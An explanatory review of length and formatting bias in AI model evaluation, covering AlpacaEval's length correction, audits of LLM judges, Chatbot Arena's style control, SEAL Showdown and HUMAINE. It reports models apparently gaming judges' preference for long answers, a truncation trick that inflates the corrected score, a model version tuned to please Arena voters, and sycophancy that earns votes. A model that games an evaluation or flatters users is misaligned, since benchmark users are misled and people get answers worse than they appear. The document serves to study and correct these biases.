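The regression predicts the figure at equal length, without anyone shortening the responses and asking the judge again. It estimates φ from whether the model does better on the instructions where it writes more, but a model may write more on those instructions because it has more to say. If a model always writes far more than the baseline, the length term hardly varies, and the regression can't easily separate the effect of length from the strength of the model.

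### What the correction changed

The table shows how the correction changed the win rate for each kind of prompt. Each cell lists the raw win rate, then the length-controlled one.

| Model | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
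| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 → 4.5 | 2.6 → 5.9 | 2.9 → 6.8 |

The spread across the three prompts, which Dubois and colleagues measure relative to the size of the scores, fell from 25% to 10%. Most of the improvement comes from GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. The range for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 shrank only from 14 points to 12, and the range for GPT-3.5 grew slightly. Both models' relative spread still fell because the correction raised their scores overall.

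The correction also reordered the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose responses were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. A Mistral model from the company Snorkel fell eight places; its responses were about 28% longer than the baseline's. Closed models generally gained, and the largest losses were among open models trained with human feedback. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer responses, though it doesn't prove that anyone did so on purpose.

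Correcting for length can create a new way to game the score. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's responses, kept those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut all the others to a few characters. The resulting set had a raw win rate of 3.7%. A simple version of the regression attributed the losses to the short responses and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Adding a penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's weakness first, lowered this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

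They also compared two simpler corrections. One divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference, and the other computes separate win rates for longer and shorter responses and then averages them. Each reduced the spread across prompts to 15%, but the second raised the score of the truncated responses by 40.8 points.

The regression removes only the effect of length. The benchmark's documentation, tatsu-lab's *alpaca eval*, warns that automatic judges may favour style over factual accuracy. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could also include other features, such as lists.

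Responses of equal length can also contain different amounts of information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in the response, which depends on length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews this work and describes the benchmark that came out of it, AdapAlpaca. In AdapAlpaca, the judge compares each response with a reference of similar length, so its verdict at similar length doesn't have to be predicted.

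### What agreement with Chatbot Arena can prove

To test whether the length-corrected score still reflects quality, Dubois and colleagues compared its ranking of 38 models with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote. Correcting for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, which means the typical difference between a model's two ranks (the root mean square) fell from about 3.8 places to 2.2. They describe the increase as significant, but their bootstrap test gives a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

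Even if the increase in correlation were certain, it would not show that the corrected judge handles style correctly, because Arena voters reward length too. Suppose the voters give length a weight of 0.2 and the raw judge gives it 0.6. A corrected judge with a weight of 0 is closer to the voters than the raw judge is, so the correlation would probably rise even though the correction had gone too far. The increase is good evidence that the raw judge over-rewarded the longer models on this leaderboard, but it can't show that zero is the right weight for length or that the voters were judging substance. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its voters may attend to surface features more than to accuracy.

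A correlation between rankings is also weak evidence that the judge's individual comparisons are right. The 38 models ranged widely in ability, and a judge can put such models in nearly the right order while getting many individual comparisons wrong.

### Comparing judges with people one response at a time

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, looked at individual responses and reached almost the opposite conclusion about length. They assume that people give each response, or pair of responses, an underlying score, and that the judge's score is a distorted version of it:

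judge's score = β × human score + γ₁ × feature₁ + γ₂ × feature₂ + …

A positive γ means that the judge gives a feature more weight than people do. The human scores can't be observed directly, so the researchers find the values of β and γ that best predict the recorded human ratings from the judge's scores and the features. They started from 47 features, merged the ones that overlapped, and tested six judges on 5,000 single-question comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They also used about 2,800 rated responses from BigGen Bench, a benchmark with detailed scoring criteria.

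Length had a negative γ for all six judges on both datasets. For GPT-4.1 on the Arena data, γ was −0.54, so in the fitted model, when people would find two responses equally good, each standard deviation of extra length cuts that judge's odds of favouring the longer one by about 40%. The judges may still favour longer responses, but less than Arena voters do. Creative and engaging responses also did better with people than with the judges. On the Arena data, bold text did better with the judges than with people, with a γ between 0.25 and 0.77 for all six judges.

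Maia Polo and colleagues report the same pattern for length with GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's judge. They suggest that their results conflict with those of Dubois and colleagues because one study compares individual responses and the other compares whole models, and they consider individual responses the more reliable basis. If they are right, removing a judge's preference for longer responses would make its choices agree less with those of Arena voters.

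Random error in the judge's score, which the formula doesn't allow for, could also explain the finding about length. If a judge weights length exactly as people do but makes random mistakes, its score is an imperfect measure. If people also tend to prefer the longer response, length then helps to predict the human choice even when the score is known, and the analysis would report a negative γ for length. Random error could produce the result for bold text only if people tended to prefer responses with less of it, other things being equal, so the evidence that judges overvalue bold text is somewhat stronger. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that their estimates are associations and depend on their statistical model being roughly right.

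The framework can also correct the judges. With 20 to 320 human ratings, it converted a judge's scores into probabilities that matched human ratings better than the raw output did. Rescaling the scores without using any style features produced most of that improvement.

### Two audits from 2026

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges compared the 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers in MT-Bench, which also have human verdicts. The largest correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, so length accounted for about 0.01% of the variation in its verdicts. The researchers conclude that verbosity has become much less of a practical concern, at least with standard prompts for comparing two answers.

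Values this low are surprising because longer answers often contain more, so even a judge that ignored length should favour them somewhat. Norman and colleagues give no matching correlation for the human verdicts, which would show whether longer answers in this dataset really were better. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically shift a correlation by about 0.02, twice the largest value they report. A calculation error could also produce such low values. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so even a strong preference for longer answers would cancel out if the analysis combined the two orders without reversing the length difference. In defining the measure, Norman and colleagues don't explain how it combines the two orders.

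Norman and colleagues say their measure follows Dubois and colleagues, but it is a plain correlation with no terms for the model or the instruction. They don't claim that the bias has gone, because they used a single prompt and suppressed the reasoning that some models normally do before answering.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used pairs of answers designed to differ in only one feature. For length, a model expanded 50 short answers without adding facts. For formatting, each of 50 answers appeared once in markdown (the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text) and once as plain prose. The judge could choose either answer or call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other version, so it ranges from −1 to 1. All five of Soumik's judges were also among Norman and colleagues' 21.

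| Judge | Correlation of length with verdict, MT-Bench | Bias towards the longer version | Bias towards markdown | Chose markdown, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | 0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | 0.10 | 53% |
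| Two human annotators | | | | 57% |

With 50 pairs, the length scores have standard errors of up to 0.14. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the longer version, but the true scores for Claude and GPT-4o could easily be zero. The pairs are also less clean than intended, because 16 of the 50 "expanded" answers were shorter than the originals. The judges recognised missing content, since each preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time when Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length.

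The last column shows whether people share the judges' preference for markdown. Soumik and one volunteer read 30 of the formatting pairs, in random order, and picked the response they would rather read and use. They chose markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, which is close to chance. Soumik excluded a third annotator, who had chosen the first response every time.

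The human figure is rough. Soumik gives it a margin of 13 points either way, but this treats the 60 choices as independent, when they come from two people reading the same 30 pairs. One of the two had also designed the study. People saw the markdown as rendered headings and bold text, whereas a language model reads the markup symbols. Still, both Gemini models would be well above the human rate even if it were really 70%.

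Llama's 73% understates how often it favored markdown over prose, because it rated most of the remaining pairs as ties and chose prose only 3% of the time. Excluding ties, Llama chose markdown about 96% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 57% of the time, the same rate as the human annotators, who recorded no ties.

The two audits' main findings concern different features, so they do not necessarily conflict. A judge's scores can be unaffected by length and still be higher for responses with headings and lists. Norman and colleagues did not measure formatting.

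Even on length, both sets of results could be correct. Two answers in MT-Bench differ in accuracy, completeness and other respects, so a slight preference for length rarely decides the verdict. Soumik's pairs remove those differences, so a slight preference can decide nearly every case. Both studies also ran the judges at a temperature at or near 0, which makes a model give its most probable answer almost every time. A judge with only a slight preference for markdown would therefore choose it consistently. Gemini's 97% measures how consistent its preference is, not how large a difference in quality would overturn it.

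Formatting could therefore decide a leaderboard comparison between two nearly equal models, but make little difference when one is clearly better. The effect also varies by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics, but Claude had no preference for creative writing, where GPT-4o leaned towards prose. Soumik suggests that structure may help readers with technical answers. The 30-pair comparison with people isn't divided by subject, so it can't test this.

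Soumik also tried to improve the judges by changing their instructions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias towards markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A combined method, which added scoring criteria to the reasoning and ran every comparison in both orders, raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on 400 MT-Bench pairs from 58.0% to 69.5%, the largest gain on that benchmark. But it did not make Claude less sensitive to style. Claude's bias towards markdown rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, and its length bias moved from −0.12 to 0.14.

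## Separating style from model strength in human votes: Chatbot Arena

AlpacaEval's developers used Chatbot Arena votes as their standard, although Arena voters also favor longer responses. In August 2024, the Arena's researchers began correcting for this by adding length and formatting to the regression that turns votes into a ranking, much as AlpacaEval had done for an automatic judge.

Visitors to the Arena can pick one of two anonymous answers, call a tie or mark both as bad. They learn which models wrote the answers only after voting. Since May 2025 they have also been able to continue the conversation after voting, in which case the site draws two new models and gives them the winning answer as context (LMArena, *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, 2025). In the dataset described there, about 70% of the votes were the first in their conversation.

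The research group LMSYS ran the site at first. It later became a company, LMArena, which now calls itself Arena.

### Four style features in the regression

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) starts from a puzzle that users had raised. GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked beside much larger ones, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience suggested. To see whether style was the reason, the researchers extended the Bradley-Terry model:

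P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength difference + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z terms compare the two answers on length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), number of headers, number of bold passages and number of list items. Each has the form

z = normalize((amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)).

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. A 20-token gap is 0.02 on this scale for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

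The regression gives every model its own strength, so the length coefficient doesn't simply reflect strong models writing long answers. It depends on whether model A beats model B more often than usual when A's answer is longer than usual compared with B's. The correction then applies this coefficient to the habitual length differences between models. AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, but the Arena fits one for all of them. This makes the estimate more stable but assumes that extra length helps every model equally.

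LMSYS fitted the regression with length alone, with markdown alone and with both.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest coefficient, and LMSYS describes the markdown effects as second-order. But the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the regression omits length. Answers with many list items tend to be long, so the coefficient for either feature can include part of the other's effect.

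### What a coefficient of 0.24 means

The Arena's researchers refitted the regression with more features in April 2025, and *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a length coefficient of 0.2381. LMSYS's post doesn't define "normalize", so the unit of length behind this coefficient is unstated, but it is very probably one standard deviation. *MedArena* uses that unit for the same kinds of features, and LMSYS says that coefficients need proper normalisation before they can be compared.

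On that reading, an answer that is one standard deviation longer has e^0.2381 = 1.27 times the odds of winning. Between equally strong models, it wins about 56% of the time instead of 50%. If the unit were the plain ratio, which can't exceed 1, even an enormously longer answer would gain at most six points, which would be surprisingly little.

The posts don't give the standard deviation either, so readers can't convert the coefficient into a number of words. If the standard deviation were 0.3, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would be about 1.9 times as long.

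Six percentage points can matter on a leaderboard because the top models have similar ratings. On the Arena's scale, a 400-point gap means the higher-rated model has ten-to-one odds of winning, a convention explained in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French comparison site Compar:IA. A coefficient of 0.2381 is therefore worth about 41 points. In an example without style control from *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's release of its ranking code, only 37 points separate second and tenth place. A model whose answers were typically one standard deviation longer than its opponents' could therefore rank several places higher because of length.

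### How the ranking changed

The table gives the ranks of some of the models in LMSYS's post. The last two columns cover only hard prompts, a subset that the Arena ranks separately.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both | Hard prompts, no control | Hard prompts, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
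| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

The two small models fell far in the ranking, which fits the suspicion that style had raised their positions. Both Claude models rose. ChatGPT-4o stayed first in every version, so its lead did not depend on these four features. LMSYS says Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but with both controls its overall rank did not change, and it gained one place on hard prompts.

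Claude 3 Opus gained eight places when the regression controlled for markdown and only two when it controlled for length. The term "second-order" therefore fits the markdown coefficients better than their effect on a particular model's rank. A model that uses far less formatting than its rivals can lose votes for having fewer lists, fewer headers and less bold text, and those three coefficients add up to 0.21 when the regression leaves out length.

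The ranks exaggerate some of the movements. Five models shared sixth place before the correction, so a small change in score could separate them by several places. Arena now gives each model its own rank and also shows the best and worst ranks that the uncertainty in the scores allows.

### Tone and emoji

By 2025, models on the Arena had become more expressive, and Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether this helped the models. They counted the emoji in each answer and had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, classify the tone as very negative, negative, neutral, positive or very positive. They instructed it to judge only how the chatbot expressed itself and to ignore the user's messages and the subject of the conversation. It gave each conversation a single label.

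| Feature | Coefficient with length and markdown included | Coefficient without them |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |

People tended to favour friendly and enthusiastic answers over neutral ones. Emoji had almost no association with winning once the regression controlled for tone. When the regression also includes length and markdown, the coefficient for "very positive" shrinks by about a third and the one for "neutral" by 44%, so part of the apparent appeal of enthusiasm comes from those answers also being longer or more formatted. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they scaled the tone labels, so the tone coefficients can't be converted into win probabilities the way the length coefficient can.

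Tone appears to matter more in the raw win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these rates don't control for which model wrote each answer, so they would overstate the effect of tone if stronger models also tended to be more positive. Very negative answers are an exception to the preference for warmth, beating negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users ask for negativity, with prompts such as "Roast me", and vote for models that comply.

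The labels also mix tone with quality. LMArena published a sample conversation for each label. In the "negative" sample, a user asks how many sisters Sally has, given that she has three brothers who each have two sisters. The model scolds the user for mentioning that Sally is a girl, then answers seven, when the right answer is one. In the "neutral" sample, the model fails to write the ten-word sentence the user asked for. Someone who voted against either answer may have been voting against the mistake. The "very negative" sample, however, is a blunt but correct reply to a question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge.

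Chen and colleagues report that when they controlled for all the features, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose noticeably. These changes are relative to the uncorrected ranking, so length and formatting contributed to them along with tone.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick at the beginning of April 2025. The launch announcement advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", a score that put Maverick in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (2025), which quotes the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison at first assumed the ranked model was the one people could download. He added a correction when he noticed the words "experimental chat version".

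On 8 April Willison quoted a statement from LMArena announcing the release of more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for public review. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy the way it expected developers to, and had not been clear enough that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to add the released version to the site and update its policies. Its leaderboard policy of September 2025 limits the ranking to models that are generally available.

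The news site The Decoder describes the experimental model's answers in the published comparisons as longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons (*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). In response to complaints about the released models' uneven quality, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said the services hosting them still needed to stabilise their implementations. He denied that Meta had trained on test sets, a different accusation from tuning a model to please voters.

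Style control moved the experimental version of Maverick from second place to fifth, whereas the released version ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder cautions that scores often differed only marginally, so the gap in rank may look larger than it was. Even so, length and markdown probably explain only a small part of it. Meta may have made the experimental version more pleasant to talk to in ways that style control's four features don't measure, or better at answering the kinds of questions that Arena visitors ask. Emoji are an unlikely explanation if they affected votes for Maverick as they did for other models.

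### The default ranking since 2025

Style control began as an optional setting on the Arena's leaderboard. It has been the default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same four features to rate models from votes. The scores that readers first see in the text ranking are therefore adjusted for length and formatting.

The search leaderboard, for models that search the web, is an exception. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this leaderboard went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model in August 2025 because style had different effects in search. Search answers contain links and citations, so style weights learned from ordinary chat may not suit them.

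In May 2026 Arena also began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons partway through. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the previous turns. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression. The second bias may be related to style, since LMArena had found in the 2025 data that Gemini models did better in later rounds when the earlier answers also came from Gemini models.

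LMArena reports that the style coefficients stayed "fairly stable" over time in an analysis of votes up to July 2025, but it shows them only in charts.

### SEAL Showdown and the effect of waiting

People showed similar preferences on a second leaderboard, where they compared answers while using a model. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application in which registered users talk to a model of their choice. The application occasionally invites them to compare that model's next answer with another model's. They can decline before seeing either answer. If they accept, both answers appear at the same time, without the models' names, and the conversation continues from the one they prefer.

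An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These raw rates don't account for which models wrote the answers, and 2,000 tokens is a very large difference, so they don't contradict the Arena's 56%, which is for a length difference of one standard deviation between equally strong models.

Scale AI controls for the differences between the two answers in length, number of markdown elements, and loading time. An extra 100 tokens count the same whether the answers are short or long, because Scale AI doesn't divide each difference by the sum of the two answers' values. It publishes the direction of each effect but no coefficients. The effect on the ranks varied with which factor was controlled for.

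| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length control. OpenAI's o3 gained from the markdown control because its API often returned plain text, which Scale AI displayed without formatting it. A developer could probably fix that with one line of instructions, so the raw ranking partly measured a default setting, although the plain text was what users had to read.

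Surprisingly, users were more likely to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may unconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of a more thorough answer, but adds that something it didn't measure could be responsible. That factor could be reasoning. The "thinking" versions of Claude are slower because they work through a problem before they answer, and Scale AI found that they beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. If a model takes longest on the prompts where reasoning helps most, slow answers will win more often even if users don't care about the wait. Controlling for loading time would then lower a model's score for the reasoning that improved its answers. Thinking Opus falls from second to seventh with that control alone. It falls only to third with all three controls, perhaps because long answers also take longer to load, so loading time acted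 as a proxy for length when it was the only control.

Like the Arena's visitors, Scale AI's users are not representative of the public. Their median age is 31, and 89% have a college education. Users with fewer than 20 comparisons supplied 95% of the votes, though, so the votes don't come mainly from a few enthusiasts. The preference for longer answers may still be limited to particular groups and settings, since HUMAINE, a study with a population sample, did not find that longer answers win.

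### Whether extra length is merit or decoration

A style coefficient can't show whether voters reward length or the information that usually comes with it. If a model's answers are longer because they cover exceptions that its rivals leave out, controlling for length removes some of the credit it deserves. Without the control, a model that restates the question and adds a summary will rank higher if voters reward the look of thoroughness. Both models can have the same votes and token counts, so a regression on only those data can't distinguish them.

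A little algebra shows how the two explanations combine. Let d be the weight that voters give to length itself and a the weight they give to useful information. Suppose that each extra standard deviation of length comes with r extra units of information on average. A regression that includes length but not information will estimate roughly

γ = d + a × r.

A coefficient of 0.24 could mean that d is 0.24 and the extra words contain nothing voters value. It could equally mean that a × r is 0.34 and d is −0.10, so voters want the information but would prefer it in fewer words. Style control subtracts the whole 0.24 in both cases. The captions that Kapur and colleagues tested are closer to the second case, since readers wanted added detail but not padding.

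The terms for model strength don't solve this problem, because here, as on AlpacaEval, a model may write more on the prompts where it has more to say.

Liu (2026) independently analyzed the Arena's July 2025 data and met the same difficulty. Liu predicted the winner from 11 features such as word count, headings and flattery, without looking at the content. Given one winning and one losing answer at random, the prediction ranked the winner higher 65.6% of the time. When Liu compared only models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, this figure fell to 58.5%, compared with 53% for a prediction based on which models were competing. The coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14. These drops suggest that much of the simple association between length and winning comes from stronger models writing more, an effect the Arena's model terms are meant to remove.

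The evidence supports a weaker claim than Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models. The 58.5% figure is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Also, two models with equal win rates can still give one good and one bad answer to the same question. If the good answer usually has more paragraphs, the number of paragraphs will predict the winner even if it didn't influence any voters.

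The Arena's researchers concede most of the objection. LMSYS says that its analysis is "still observational" and that length may correlate with quality in ways the analysis doesn't account for. It gives the example that working through a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. LMSYS also says that deciding what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. Chen and colleagues repeat the warning for tone. *What Wins a Vote?*, which applies the Arena's method to French votes, states that the corrected rating "should not be read as pure skill".

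Even if length has some value, there is still an argument for style control based on how developers respond to rankings. Without it, any extra words that win votes raise a model's score, whereas with it, they must win more votes than the same amount of extra length wins on average. A developer who adds a useful example can still gain, while one who adds an empty closing paragraph will usually lose. The Maverick episode suggests that this protection is limited, because developers can turn to features that the regression leaves out.

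Which ranking is more useful also depends on how the reader plans to use the model. The uncorrected votes are closer to the experience of someone who will use the answers at whatever length the model gives them. The corrected score is the better guide for someone who will tell the model how long to write, provided that the model would do as well at the new length, which is an untested assumption of the regression.

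An experiment could test this, and *Does style matter?* announced plans for randomised trials of length and markdown. A study of a different outcome shows why assigning length is better than adjusting for it afterwards. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) examined how training a model in a new style affected what its answers disclosed. When the researchers added length to their regression, the estimated effect of the training changed sign. They judged that they had over-adjusted, because the training itself had changed the length. They then instructed the models to write about 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters and compared the results by assigned rather than actual length. Varying the assigned length reproduced most of the difference in disclosure, although the researchers note that this does not prove the original training worked through length.

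An equivalent experiment on the Arena would ask some of the competing models, chosen at random, for shorter answers and count how many votes they lose. This would measure the effect of asking for brevity, including the effect of losing whatever the models cut. To test whether voters reward length itself, the site would also have to show them two answers with the same information, one of them padded.

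## A population sample in which longer answers do not win: HUMAINE

Arena visitors and Scale AI's users both vote for longer answers more often than for shorter ones. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports no such advantage for longer answers. Prolific is a company that recruits people for paid online research, and HUMAINE is its ongoing comparison of language models. The results up to June 2026 cover 51 models, 23,707 people from the general population of the UK and the US, and 50,769 votes in which the person chose a winner.

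Prolific has a commercial interest in these results, because a finding that recruited people give a cleaner signal than volunteers would help its business. In a company product update, Sinha (2025) says that leading AI laboratories needed Prolific's participants to evaluate their models. Prolific doesn't release the conversations, so nobody else can rescore them.

### How people compare the models

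*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the method and reports results from an earlier stage that covered 28 models. Participants choose their own topic and type into a single box, which sends each message to two unnamed models. They must send at least three messages, and the median conversation has six turns. They then compare the models on four dimensions: task performance and reasoning; communication style; how smoothly the interaction went; and trust, ethics and safety. Finally, they pick an overall winner. They can choose a tie in any of these comparisons. The task takes about 15 minutes and pays £9 an hour.

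The researchers recruited people in 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the ranking to match census figures. The weighting can't correct for other differences between people who sign up for paid online studies and everyone else. About 72% of the conversations in the earlier data were requests for information, and health was the most common subject.

A language model scored the content of the conversations afterwards; participants didn't rate length or flattery. In the earlier paper, the scoring model was GPT-4.1. Its prompt includes a five-point scale for whether the user's goal was achieved, on which 4 means the goal was fully met and 5 means the model being scored also "provided value beyond request". The prompt has no scale for verbosity or sycophancy. *The State of HUMAINE* uses scores for both but doesn't print the scales, so readers can't tell what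 the scoring model counted as wordy or flattering.

### What the winning answers had more of

Prolific calculated how the odds of winning change when one model's side of the conversation scores a standard deviation higher than the other's on a feature. The first column of the table shows this change across all votes pooled together. The second shows it with model strength held fixed using a Bradley-Terry model, and the third converts the second into the higher-scoring side's chance of winning when the two models are equally strong.

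| Feature | Pooled odds ratio | Odds ratio at equal model strength | Chance of winning at equal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (goal achieved) | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

Of these three, substance helped the most, flattery helped a little, and verbosity hurt slightly. At equal model strength, how engaging the conversation was (1.31) and how well the answer fitted the user's situation (1.21) mattered about as much as substance.

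Prolific says the crowd rewarded substance over flattery "2.5 to 1". That figure is the ratio of "taste wins" to "cheap wins", which was 2.49. In a taste win, the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering. In a cheap win, a less effective answer won while being wordier or more flattering. The ratio depends partly on how often each kind of pair came up, so the regression's odds ratios are a more direct comparison. On a logarithmic scale, a standard deviation of substance counts about 2.2 times as much as one of flattery, so Prolific's summary is roughly right.

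The pooled figure for sycophancy is much higher than the figure at equal model strength because the pooled data mix the effect of flattery with the other ways in which models that flatter differ from the rest. Suppose the more flattering answer wins 55% of the time between equally strong models, and a strong model beats a weak one 70% of the time when neither flatters more. If half the comparisons are between equally strong models and half are between a strong and a weak one, the pooled result depends on which model flatters more in the unequal pairs.

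| Who flatters in the unequal pairs | Flattering answer wins, equal pairs | Flattering answer wins, unequal pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weak model | 55 of 100 | 34 of 100 | 44.5% |
| The strong model | 55 of 100 | 74 of 100 | 64.5% |

Flattery has the same real effect in both rows, but its apparent effect also reflects the other qualities of the models that flatter. It therefore looks harmful when weak models flatter and more beneficial than it is when strong models do.

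Prolific says that about 60% of the pooled effect comes from "weak models that happen to be sycophantic". But weak, sycophantic models would lower the pooled odds ratio, as in the first row, and Prolific's pooled figure is higher. The models that flatter more must therefore also tend to win more for other reasons. This fits Prolific's findings that reasoning models tend to be less sycophantic than the opponents they beat and finish in the lower half of the preference ranking. However, Prolific also says that the models that rely on flattery are near the bottom, and it doesn't publish the sycophancy scores for individual models that would settle the matter.

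The difference matters because a reward model is trained on pooled pairs, without being given which model wrote each answer. Prolific warns that it would learn a bonus for flattery more than twice the real size. This would be true if the reward model could detect only flattery. A reward model that processes the whole answer can also learn what else made the flattering models popular, so its error would probably be smaller. It would still learn the real bonus, which has a confidence interval of 1.10 to 1.15 and, according to Prolific, doesn't shrink when the analysis controls for substance.

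### The limit on predicting a vote

Prolific also tried to predict each vote from the conversation, using length, structure, hedging, sycophancy and a language model's quality scores. The predictions were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tuning the predictor changed this by less than half a percentage point. Sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, reached only 59%. Having a language model read both responses and directly predict the winner changed the accuracy by about one percentage point, even when the model also saw the person's earlier reasoning.

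In another attempt, Prolific showed a language model which response each person had chosen and had it explain why. Prolific turned the explanations into features, such as whether a response cited named sources or committed to a recommendation, then had the features scored again without revealing which response had won. Adding these blind scores made the predictions 1.4 points worse. The explanations had sounded convincing but depended on knowing the outcome. Any study that shows its scoring model the winner could be misled in the same way.

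The 66% is partly a result of how HUMAINE chooses its pairs. Petrova and colleagues used an algorithm that favours pairs with uncertain outcomes, because these help most in ranking the models. Votes on these pairs are also the hardest to predict, so the same predictor would probably do better on randomly chosen pairs.

Prolific also sees support for a natural limit in the finding that a single factor explains 65% of the variation across the five ratings each person gives. This suggests that people mostly record one overall impression. The similarity between 65% and 66% is probably a coincidence, because the 65% measures how closely a person's ratings agree with each other and would be the same however well the text predicted them.

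Some of the remaining third must be noise, but Prolific hasn't yet measured how much by asking the same people to repeat the same comparisons. It did find that people decide in consistent ways. In 42% of decisive votes, people preferred the winner on nearly every dimension. In 41%, one or more dimensions decided the vote and the rest were tied. In the other 17%, people chose a model overall despite preferring its rival on at least one dimension. Someone who had shown one of these patterns once was 2.7 times as likely to show it again as chance would predict. Age, country, education and ethnicity explained only about 1% of the differences in these patterns.

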